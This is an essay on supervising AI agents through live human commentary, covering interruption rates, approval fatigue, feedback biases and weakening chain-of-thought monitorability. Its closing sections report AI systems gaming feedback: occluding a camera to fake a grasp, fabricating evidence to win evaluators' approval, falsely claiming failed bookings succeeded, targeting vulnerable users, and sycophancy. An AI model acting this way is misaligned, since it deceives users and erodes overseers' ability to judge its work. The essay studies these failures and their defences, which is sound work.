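Records from coding agents show how people supervise agents when nobody is paying them to watch. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code, a turn lasted from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. People who had used it for about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent work without asking permission in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users.

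Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking every action and instead watch for signs of trouble. This is plausible, but they may also give the agent harder tasks, in which more goes wrong. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many serious mistakes users missed.

Users often interrupted agents for reasons other than preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction, at 32%. Another 17% of interruptions came from users who thought the agent was stuck, slow or doing too much, and 7% came from users who had enough help to continue on their own.

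In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions from public projects, users interrupted Claude Code at a similar rate, stopping 3.5% to 5.2% of its turns. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure much more often, after about 46% of their prompts, so most of this commentary came once the agent had finished its turn. It came too late to stop what the agent had already done, but it could still lead the agent to repair its work and could serve as training data.

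Waiting is often sensible because most turns are short. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds in *SWE-chat* and 45 seconds in Anthropic's larger sample, so a user can let the agent finish and then read the result. But one turn in a thousand in *SWE-chat* lasted at least 55 minutes. Watching the screen for that long is more like taking Mackworth's clock test of sustained attention than having a conversation.

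The difficulty grows when one person supervises several agents. Suppose someone checks ten screens in rotation, spending five seconds on each. If a problem can appear on any screen at any time, it will go unseen for about 20 seconds on average and 45 seconds at most. By then, a median turn in *SWE-chat* would already be over. A spoken warning takes another 1.1 to 1.9 seconds after the person sees the problem, so faster speech recognition would make almost no difference.

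In 48% of the Claude Code sessions in *SWE-chat*, the agent handed at least one task to another agent. A user who thinks they are watching one agent may be responsible for several, including some they can't easily follow.

An agent that stops to ask a question doesn't depend on a person noticing a problem, but it won't ask about a mistake it doesn't recognise. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In *SWE-chat*, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. The two collections cover different users and may count questions differently, so it isn't clear how far users can rely on the agent to ask.

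### Stop buttons and approval before action

A stop button is about a second faster than speech because nobody has to finish a word and no software has to recognise it. At 50 km/h, the car travels around 14 metres in that time. The button also works in a noisy room, but the observer needs a free hand near it. A press doesn't explain what went wrong, though the observer can explain afterwards, as with OLAF.

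If an agent needs approval before it acts, a person's comment can't come too late to stop it. The agent proposes an action and waits, so the person can take a minute to think before the action can do any harm. This suits an agent that is about to send an email, but not a robot that has to adjust its balance many times per second.

The main drawback is the demand on the person's attention. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on software architecture or security. A quick yes-or-no request probably takes less time to recover from, but an agent may make dozens in a day.

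People respond by paying less attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but the experiment with the dangerous command suggests that many people approve without reading.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code won't reveal every action, because an agent can read a file of passwords or delete data without leaving any trace in the program it produces. The developers were not a representative sample, and they may have made their own habits sound better than they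 are.

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most approval requests in Claude Code with an automated check, called auto mode, which blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's systems. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

In the test with 1,053 people, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. It also did equally well at the beginning and end of a session. This is strong evidence that the check is better than tired people at recognising obviously dangerous commands. But a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so a full comparison would also have to consider how rarely the check blocks safe work.

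Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, and people who prefer manual approval may be doing riskier work.

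People seem to pay more attention when the agent asks about something larger than a single command. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those users surely changed their minds rather than spotted a danger, but the rejections show that people read plans and respond to them. A plan also comes before any of the actions in it, so a comment such as "don't touch the customer database" can arrive in time to prevent a mistake.

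Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give their agents more freedom. Besides reliability, more than half of the answers mentioned limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of what it was doing, or a way to undo it. Each of these also makes live commentary more useful, because limits reduce the damage an agent can do before anyone speaks, a clear view helps the observer notice a problem sooner, and a late remark is still worth acting on if the agent's actions can be undone.

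For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. Its experiment suggests they should see as few other requests as possible beforehand.

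## How far can an observer's words be trusted?

Even a timely comment can be wrong. An observer may praise poor work, blame a sensible choice for a result that was bad luck, or misunderstand what the agent is doing. Random errors, like the answers some Tesla drivers gave just to clear the screen, partly cancel out over many remarks, but the agent learns consistent errors more thoroughly as commentary accumulates.

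### Too much praise

People who train agents tend to praise more than they criticise, even when the agent is doing badly. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) gathered evidence of this from several experiments. In one, by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. In the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst, 16 of the 18 trainers gave more praise than criticism. In two other experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive reward than negative, and the last gave equal amounts. Eight of them were teaching Tetris agents that couldn't clear ten lines in a game. Speech shows the same tendency, although when Knierim and colleagues limited 14 teachers to "yes" and "no", only five said "yes" significantly more often.

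Extra praise does little harm if the agent only compares the immediate rewards of its actions, because the best action can still earn the most. But if the agent adds up the rewards it expects over time, it may earn more by never finishing the task, like the robot that paced back and forth with the tea.

Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. They studied it in a small grid game in which a simulated robot had to reach water at least 19 steps away. Suppose the trainer gives a reward of 1 for each step along the shortest route and an average of 0.5 per step for walking in circles. The table shows the total reward for each behaviour. With a discount factor of 0, only the next reward counts.

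| Discount factor | Shortest route, then the episode ends | Circling forever | Shortest route, then start again, forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.99 | 17.4 | 50.0 | 100.0 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, circling is worth almost three times as much as reaching the water, even though the trainer clearly prefers the direct route. Ordinary reinforcement learning systems rarely use a factor below 0.9.

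The same thing happened with rewards from real people. Knox and Stone took 19 reward models, each trained on one person's feedback in the Mountain Car game, and used them to train new agents. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 agents did as badly as the test allowed, and with 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents had still learned to seek reward, since with every model the agent with a factor of 1 collected more predicted praise than the agent with a factor of 0.

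Those 19 people had originally trained a short-sighted agent, and they might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one. So the researchers had 42 people each train an agent live in the grid game, with one of five discount factors. Agents with higher factors reached the water less often. Most people whose agents had a factor of 0.99 or 1 adapted by giving more criticism than praise, but their agents still did worse than the short-sighted ones. One trainer, whose agent had a factor of 0.9, reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked.

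Knox and Stone tested two remedies. The first makes the agent short-sighted, as TAMER does. This works, but the trainer has to judge every kind of step, because the agent can't learn where the goal is and find its own way there. The second sends the robot back to the start when it reaches the water and lets it keep counting later rewards, as in the last column of the table. Agents then generally did well with any discount factor below 1. Far-sighted agents also seemed to learn more about the goal, which should help them if something blocks the usual route.

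The second remedy is less reliable in complicated tasks. The robot in the grid game could recalculate the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step, but many common learning methods mostly update their estimates for situations close to the agent's current one. When the researchers limited the robot's updates in this way, excessive praise caused problems even without a fixed ending.

### Judgements that change as the agent improves

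Trainers also change their standards. People training the virtual dog praised a mediocre route only if the dog had behaved badly before. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this is sensible teaching and that it is a mistake to treat the feedback as a fixed score.

In one model, feedback is an action's value minus the value of what the agent usually does. Suppose the observer of a tea robot values hitting a chair at 0, brushing past it at 5 and staying well clear at 10. Brushing the chair gets +5 while the robot usually hits it, but −5 once the robot usually stays clear. A reward model that averaged the two would treat brushing the chair as neutral. Praise for staying clear starts at +10 and shrinks towards zero as the behaviour becomes normal, so the same reward model might also rate staying clear as less valuable than before.

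COACH avoids this by treating each remark as a comparison with the robot's current habits, but the observer has to know those habits. An observer who takes over halfway through training, or who last saw the robot a month ago, may compare its behavior with habits it no longer has.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind a series of medical decisions. In one, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the doctor's thinking more highly if the patient survived, although the doctor had known the same things either way. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues found this effect, called outcome bias, again in 2023 with about 700 people.

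Hindsight bias is the related tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable than it was. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff had people read the same description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who didn't know the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34% on average. Those who were also told that the British won put it at about 57%.

Someone who reviews an agent's work afterwards is prone to both biases. If a coding agent deletes a folder without checking its contents, and the folder turns out to be empty, the reviewer may see nothing wrong. The reviewer may also blame an agent for a decision that was reasonable at the time, because it lost a file despite checking carefully.

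Outcomes contain information about decisions, but an agent needs many of them to learn from. Suppose the tea robot spills 10% of the time on a fast route and 1% of the time on a slow one. A reviewer who sees only whether the tea spilled will eventually prefer the slow route. But if the robot tries each route once, there is an 89% chance that both trips end the same way, which gives the reviewer no reason to prefer either. A live observer who says "too fast" can distinguish the routes on the first trip.

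Live commentary protects against outcome bias only until the observer sees the outcome. An observer who shouts "Careless!" as the tea hits the floor may be judging the spill more than the driving. A system could give more weight to remarks made before anything went wrong, but the earlier a remark comes, the more the observer has to guess.

The best comparisons of live and retrospective comments come from research on people who comment on their own work. In 2003 Maaike van den Haak and colleagues asked 40 students to test an online library catalogue. Half thought aloud while they used it, and half worked in silence and then commented on a video of their session. The two groups revealed similar sets of problems with the catalogue, but those who spoke while working were less successful at the tasks. The study wasn't about judging decisions, so it can't show which kind of comment contains less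 outcome bias. Few researchers, if any, have compared the two kinds by training the same agent on each.

Asking reviewers to ignore the outcome does little good. When Fischhoff tried it, people who knew the result still gave it too high a probability. Hal Arkes and colleagues had more success in a 1988 experiment, in which 194 neuropsychologists read a patient's case history. Those who knew the diagnosis overestimated how likely it had been, but the bias was smaller among those who first had to write a reason for each possible diagnosis. When an agent is recorded, a simpler remedy that seems worth testing is to cut the video before the outcome. The reviewer then has more time to think than a live observer, and still doesn't know how things ended.

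### Who is being praised?

Sports broadcasts contain huge amounts of live commentary, but commentators may describe the same play differently depending on who made it. In *Investigating Sports Commentator Bias within a Large Corpus of American Football Broadcasts*, Merullo, Yeh and colleagues (2019) collected transcripts of 1,455 games from 1960 to 2019. They found about 268,000 mentions of 4,668 players, used photographs to label the players as white or nonwhite, and examined the words around each name.

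Commentators were more likely to use a player's surname alone for white players than for nonwhite players in all four of the main attacking positions. For quarterbacks, who direct the attack, they did so in 20.0% of mentions of white players and 7.5% of mentions of nonwhite players. They used the first name alone more often for nonwhite quarterbacks, at 18.1% of mentions compared with 8.3% for white quarterbacks. Among words of praise, "smart", "calm" and "cool" were characteristic of comments about white players, while "athletic", "gifted" and "speed" were characteristic of comments about nonwhite players.

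Race is hard to separate from position. Only about 5% of running backs were white, so any word that suits running backs will look like a word for nonwhite players. "Strong" often appeared near the names of defensive backs partly because one of their positions is called "strong safety". The researchers tried a statistical model that gives race and position separate effects on each word, but it couldn't separate the two. Comparing quarterbacks only with other quarterbacks removes most of this problem, and the lists of praise still looked similar. But the list for nonwhite quarterbacks also included "brilliant" and "awareness". The researchers also didn't match players by how well they had played.

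This is fairly good evidence that commentators talk about the two groups differently, and weaker evidence that they reward the same play differently. Even a bias in language alone could reach an agent. A model like MineCLIP, if trained on football broadcasts, might learn that a "smart" pass is one thrown by a white player, because the video would show the player's appearance as well as the pass.

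Merullo and colleagues suggest that future studies compare players in the same position who performed equally well. A developer training agents could also replay each game with identical figures in place of the players, so that a model couldn't connect praise with appearance. That wouldn't help if the commentator had already praised the players unequally.

The broadcasts also suggest that people training robots aren't the only ones who praise more than they criticize. Of nearly 50,000 passages that contained a clearly positive or negative word, only 12.8% were negative.

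Loyalty has a more direct effect on what people report. In 1954 Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril published a study of a rough football game between Princeton and Dartmouth. They showed students from both universities the same film and asked them to mark every infraction as they watched. The 49 Princeton students marked an average of 9.8 infractions by the Dartmouth team, while the 48 Dartmouth students marked 4.3. The two groups almost agreed about Princeton's infractions, with averages of 4.2 and 4.4.

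Everyone in that study made their judgements during the action, so commenting live does not prevent bias from loyalty. An engineer commenting on an agent they built may be biased in much the same way as a fan. Collecting comments from both sides would at least reveal the disagreement, but averaging them may not give the right answer. The average for Dartmouth's infractions would be about seven, and nothing in the experiment shows that seven was correct.

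### What observers get wrong about agents

Even a neutral observer has to guess what an agent is trying to do. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied these guesses by showing people videos of agents learning. Nine people first watched an agent learn to cross a frozen lake in a simple game and said what they thought was going on. Then 34 people watched clips of two simulated robots and gave 816 written answers. One robot had to clean up dirt without breaking any vases, and the other had to push a box of medicine across a table. Participants imagined themselves as teachers but couldn't intervene.

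The observers were good at judging progress. Their ratings rose as the robots improved, and they noticed that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the other robot learned faster later. A remark such as "it's getting better" is therefore probably worth believing.

Their explanations were less reliable. One person in the first study thought that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward didn't include safety. In the second study, one person thought the cleaning robot was "systematically learning the shape of the room", and another thought it had divided the room into quadrants. The robot had no map and improved by trial and error, using a basic form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation.

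These misunderstandings harm training when they change what the observer says, which some of them wouldn't do. If an observer believes the robot remembers its mistakes like a person does, but still says "no" at the right moments, the robot learns just as well.

An observer who thinks the robot is being careful may say nothing when it passes close to a vase, and so leave out a warning it needs. An observer who mistakes a random move for a plan may say "good idea, check the corner" and reward something the robot did by chance. The most damaging assumption may be that the robot has learned a general lesson. After one "no" beside a vase, a person would avoid all the vases, but a robot that stores a separate number for each square has learned only about that one. An observer who doesn't realize this will stop teaching it too soon.

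These effects are predictions, because Hilpert and colleagues didn't let anyone give the robots feedback. Their questions may also have encouraged people to treat the robots as human. In the first study they asked what was going on in the agent's brain, and in the second they asked what goals and knowledge the robot had. They suggest that designers add displays to correct common misunderstandings, such as by showing whether a robot is repeating what worked before or aiming for an expected result. A simple version could mark every random move on the screen, so that observers don't praise it as a decision. The researchers didn't test any such display.

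### Does thinking aloud change the task?

People who comment on their own actions don't have to guess at someone else's goals, but speaking may change how they think. In 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that think-aloud reports can be trusted because people can say what is on their mind without changing the course of their thinking. In their view, putting an image or a feeling into words may slow people down, but the same thoughts follow in the same order. They held that explaining a choice can change people's thinking, because they have to work out something they might not otherwise have thought about.

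Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often don't know why they do things. In one experiment, they asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Nisbett and Wilson asked for reasons after the choice, and Ericsson and Simon also distrusted that kind of report. But live speech wouldn't fully solve the problem. A shopper thinking aloud might have said "these feel softer" and accurately reported a thought, even though the real cause of the choice was the stockings' position on the table. An agent trained on that remark would learn to choose stockings by softness.

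In 2011 Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 comparisons, covering nearly 3,500 participants, between people who spoke while doing a task and people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03). People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than those who stayed silent. Both kinds of speaking tended to slow people down.

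Game-TARS's players had to explain their thinking at important moments, which may have made them play more thoughtfully than usual. That could be an advantage when training an agent to play well, but it is a drawback for research on how people normally think.

In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, and another 60 play without being asked to speak. Players have to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. With 1, 3, 5 and 8, for example, (5 − 3 + 1) × 8 = 24. Each person had up to three minutes for each of ten problems.

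| | Thinking aloud | No request to speak |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 49% | 53% |
| Average time per problem | 125.1 seconds | 117.7 seconds |

The difference in time was statistically significant, and the difference in problems solved was close to significant (p = 0.067). The same problems were hard for both groups. The correlation between the solution rates of the think-aloud and control groups was 0.79, not significantly lower than the 0.83 between two random halves of the think-aloud group. So speaking seems to slow people down without changing which problems they find hard. It may also make them slightly less accurate, since the control group of 60 people was too small to rule that out.

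In a study by Wurgaft and colleagues, a program checked every 20 seconds whether participants were speaking enough and prompted them if they weren't. Even so, 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings, or 19%, contained nothing relevant to the problem. The rest may also be incomplete. Players mentioned an intermediate goal, such as making a 6 and a 4, in only 9% of the recordings the researchers kept. They may rarely set such goals, or set them too quickly to mention.

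Driving leaves much less room for delay than an arithmetic game, where seven extra seconds don't matter. Driving instructors sometimes teach people to describe hazards aloud as they drive. In 2010 David Crundall and colleagues found that learner drivers who had practised this later had fewer crashes in a simulator. But in 2014 Angela Young, Peter Chapman and Crundall found that people who commented while watching driving videos responded to hazards more slowly. The training seems to help people look for the right things, but talking seems to slow their responses.

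An agent that learns from both the words and the braking of a driver who comments while driving could therefore learn to brake slightly late. Wayve's expert drivers may be less affected than the people in the experiment, but it would be worth comparing their braking with and without commentary. A developer could also have drivers stay silent at the wheel and comment on a video of the drive afterwards. Commenting would then not affect their driving, but they would already know what happened next.

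### Reasoning that leaves no trace

Many software agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. An observer who reads it can object to a bad plan before the agent carries it out. This check is becoming less dependable because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that let people catch bad behaviour are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

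One of the tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for the earlier models the institute tested was about six minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people.

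OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that are better at predicting text after their initial training are also better at reasoning without writing it down. Some changes to a model's design also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more capable.

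Because some models can solve mathematics problems without writing out their working, an observer can no longer assume that an agent will write down its reasons for a difficult decision. The observer can still say "that's the wrong file" when the agent opens it, but can't correct reasons the agent never wrote down. Solving a problem silently is different from hiding a plan, though, and a model that can skip its working may still write it out in ordinary use.

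Praise is also less reliable when an agent doesn't explain its choices. Suppose an agent books the 9:40 train without writing anything, and the user says "good choice" because the 9:10 goes to the wrong station. The agent may have picked the 9:40 only because it was second on the list, and the praise would then make it more likely to pick the second train again. More observers wouldn't help, since they would all see the same click and not the reason for it.

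OpenAI mentions that people can also monitor the agent's actions and its activations, the numbers its network calculates on the way to an answer. Ordinary users can't read activations while booking a train, so researchers and automated tools have to do it. Actions are easier to use if someone can repeat the task. Repeating it with the trains in a different order would show whether the agent had chosen the right station or just the second line.

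## Can an agent learn to please the commentator instead?

An observer's biases exist before training starts, but an agent can learn to exploit them during training. Suppose the tea robot gets a reward whenever its observer says "good". It can get one by carrying the cup steadily, or by turning its back so that the observer can't see the tea spilling. If the observer says "good" in both cases, training strengthens both behaviors.

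Training rewards the agent for what the observer says, which depends on what the observer sees and feels. The agent's actions affect both, so it can earn reward by changing what the observer sees or how they feel, without doing the task any better. Whether it learns to do so depends on how easily it happens on such behaviour and how much reward that behaviour earns compared with simply doing the task. The agent doesn't need to plan a deception, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward.

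Each of the main defences weakens one of these premises.

| Defence | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Checking the outcome of the task | The reward no longer depends only on what the observer says |
| Keeping some commentary out of training | Those remarks earn the agent nothing |
| Using several independent commentators | The remarks depend less on what one person sees and feels |
| Rewarding only the immediate step | The agent gains nothing from setting up later praise |

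### Loops and bids for attention

The simplest way to collect praise without finishing a task is to go round in circles. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested whether people's praise makes this worthwhile. They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to reach a house by following a path and staying out of the garden. Each dog made a single move, and the person responded on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to 1 (a few treats). The researchers added up the responses along a six-step loop that followed the path and cut back through the garden to the start. The loop earned 1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

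Scolding the dog in the garden doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose the dog earns 0.5 for each of four good steps and −0.5 for each of two steps through the garden, so one lap is worth 1. Walking to the house also takes six steps, five worth 0.5 and the last worth 1, and then the session ends. That totals 3.5, which is less than four laps are worth. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth about 17 and going to the house about 3.4. To reduce the value of a lap to zero, the trainer would have to scold twice as hard as they praise.

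In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. After two perfect days, the dog walked the loop, and 24 people still gave it feedback with a positive total. The dogs' moves were scripted in both experiments, so the results show that people's feedback would reward a loop but don't show that an agent would find one.

Knox and Stone watched five of the far-sighted Mountain Car agents that had learned from people's key presses, and all five were repeating a loop. In the grid game, 35 of the 42 trainers' reward models contained at least one loop that gave the agent net positive reward. Half of the models from trainers who had punished more than they praised also contained such a loop.

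Ho and colleagues think people use praise to say that an action was right, and don't expect the learner to treat it as a reward to maximize. An agent that interpreted praise as intended would choose the approved action in each place and reach the house. But only 17 of the 39 people clearly gave feedback of this kind. Another 17 praised the dog for staying on the path even when it walked away from the house. An agent that used those responses to judge which action was right might still wander back and forth.

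An agent might also behave badly to get attention. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues programmed some Tetris agents to choose worse moves whenever their trainer's feedback became less frequent. Across all trainers, this did not significantly change how much feedback people gave, and these agents learned to play worse than those that always chose their best move. Among agents that had learned to play reasonably well, the misbehaving ones received more feedback, but the evidence was marginal (p < 0.1), with only 10 trainers in that group and 16 in the comparison group.

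This is weak evidence that misbehaviour attracts feedback, and no evidence that an agent would learn to misbehave for that reason. The risk is still plausible for an agent that maximises total praise over a long period. If trainers praise improvement and say little once good behaviour becomes normal, as MacGlashan and colleagues found with the virtual dog, such an agent could get more praise by lapsing and recovering than by behaving well throughout.

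Attracting feedback can also help. Li and colleagues describe their own earlier experiments, in which trainers gave more feedback when the agent showed them how it ranked against other people's agents, and the agents performed better. But *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement While Learning from Human Reward* reports a simulation in which trainers shown how uncertain the agent was about its actions could become distracted and give poor feedback that lowered the displayed uncertainty without improving the agent's performance.

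People in these experiments gave live feedback by pressing keys or using a rating scale. No published experiment seems to have shown an agent learning to game live spoken commentary, so the case for that risk rests partly on what agents have done with ratings.

### Appearances and persuasion

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot trained to grasp an object. People compared pairs of video clips and chose the one that looked closer to success. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. A live observer with the same camera view would probably have praised the apparent grasp too, but someone standing beside a real robot could have seen the gap from the side.

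Language models can mislead people who are trying hard to be accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with rewards that were based on human judgements or imitated them, then had people check the models' work. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, with the model arguing for one of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests of their own.

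| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, from people's preferences between chatbot answers | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, from people's ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, from passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

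After training, people approved of the models' answers and programs more often, but these were hardly more likely to be correct. With the model trained on ratings of arguments, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They weren't putting in less effort, since the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540).

The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their programs were harder to read, so the students relied on running tests, and some incorrect programs passed every test the students wrote. This is strong evidence that training on approval can weaken people's judgement, although the models were small and are now old. Live commentators have seconds instead of minutes to judge, which should make them easier to mislead. But they can also watch the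 agent work, and a made-up statistic is easier to catch if they can see that the agent never looked anything up.

### Targeting the people who are easiest to please

An agent that knows something about each user can please different people in different ways. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on simulated users' approval and disapproval. In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip but the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to disapprove if the assistant mentioned it, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

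In another setting, users described harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs, and some approved of answers that encouraged those urges. The model learned to give these users such answers even when they made up only 2% of the total, while it behaved properly with everyone else. It recognized them from signs in their background, for example that they depended on the chatbot or were easy to convince.

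Gaming of this kind is hard to find by sampling. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a user from the vulnerable 2%. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) also didn't distinguish this model from the original. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to target vulnerable users when they are recognizable and reward harmful answers. Another language model played the users, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people would reward such answers.

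A milder problem reached ChatGPT users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the chatbot's GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later. The update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this combined with other changes to weaken the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

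The case shows that a model can become more sycophantic in training and still pass a large company's checks. It's unclear from this case how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Thumbs-up ratings also differ from live commentary, although a user who types "great, thanks!" may be expressing much the same judgement.

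### Do reasons make gaming harder?

Richer commentary could help because a system can check the reasons a speaker gives. If the speaker says "Good, the cup's still full" instead of just "Good", a camera or a scale could confirm the claim, and an observer who has lost sight of the cup can say so. If a customer says "thanks for booking the 9:40", software can look for the booking.

But people don't always give reasons when they are most needed. Sumers and colleagues found that teachers in the shape-collecting game first used descriptive messages to correct specific behaviour, then switched to praise and criticism as their learners' scores improved. If observers do the same with agents, explanations will become rarer as the agents become more capable and their mistakes harder to see.

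An evaluator's reason can also come from the agent's own deception. One of Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved a wrong answer and explained, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct," but the model had invented the statistics. If asked to explain further, this evaluator might only have said more about why the false evidence was convincing. Wen and colleagues suggest testing whether more detailed feedback is harder to game, but their study counted only whether evaluators agreed or disagreed.

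An agent can also learn more about the speaker from rich language. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who will judge its answers, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's messages can reveal their opinions, expertise and mood, and their voice can also show impatience or doubt. If a user sighs at every warning, the agent could learn to stop warning that user.

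An agent could also exploit the system that converts words into rewards. If a separate model judges users' replies, as in OpenClaw-RL, the agent could gain by getting users to word their replies in ways the judge misreads as praise. Something close to this happened in Kongsilp's simulated shop, where the judge accepted failed purchases because the customers had thanked the model politely.

Commentators' reasons should therefore make the signal harder to game when the system checks them against something the agent can't change, and when the agent knows little about who is speaking. Without those conditions, richer commentary may give the agent more to exploit. No experiment seems to have directly compared commentary that includes reasons with simple verdicts, for example by training the same agent once on observers' full remarks and once on the same remarks reduced to "good" or "bad".

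### Checking the outcome

The most direct defence is to reward the agent for what it achieved as well as for what people said about it. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their answers were correct, the answers improved, and the models misled people far less often when they were wrong. In Kongsilp's shop, the model also kept its score when the judge could see whether each purchase was right.

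This works only as well as the check does. The reward for passing the two simplest tests was itself a check on programs, and it taught the model to write code that passed simple tests. Other goals have no reliable check. A sensor can measure how much tea arrived in the cup, but not whether the robot was polite or frightened the cat. Developers need commentary most for goals like these. An outcome check can still cover part of the task, so that a robot that leaves the cup empty fails however much the commentator praises it.

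### Rewarding only the immediate step

Some gaming takes several steps, because the agent first has to put the observer in a position where they will praise the wrong thing. A method called MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the reward for this kind of preparation. As Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe it, an overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be for the future, and the agent learns to maximize only

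r(now) + approval(now)

where the first term is the task's immediate reward and the second is the overseer's judgement of the current action. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also add the rewards from all later steps.

Suppose the tea robot can turn its back and then hurry while nobody can see the cup, or keep the cup in view and carry it carefully. The table shows the observer's approval of each step.

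| | Turn away, then hurry | Keep the cup in view |
|---|---|---|
| First step | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second step | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.7 |

An ordinary agent learns to turn away because the total is higher. With MONA, the later praise for speed doesn't count towards the first step, so the robot compares −0.2 with 0.2 and keeps the cup in view. This also removes the incentive to go round in circles, as short-sightedness did for the agents Knox and Stone trained.

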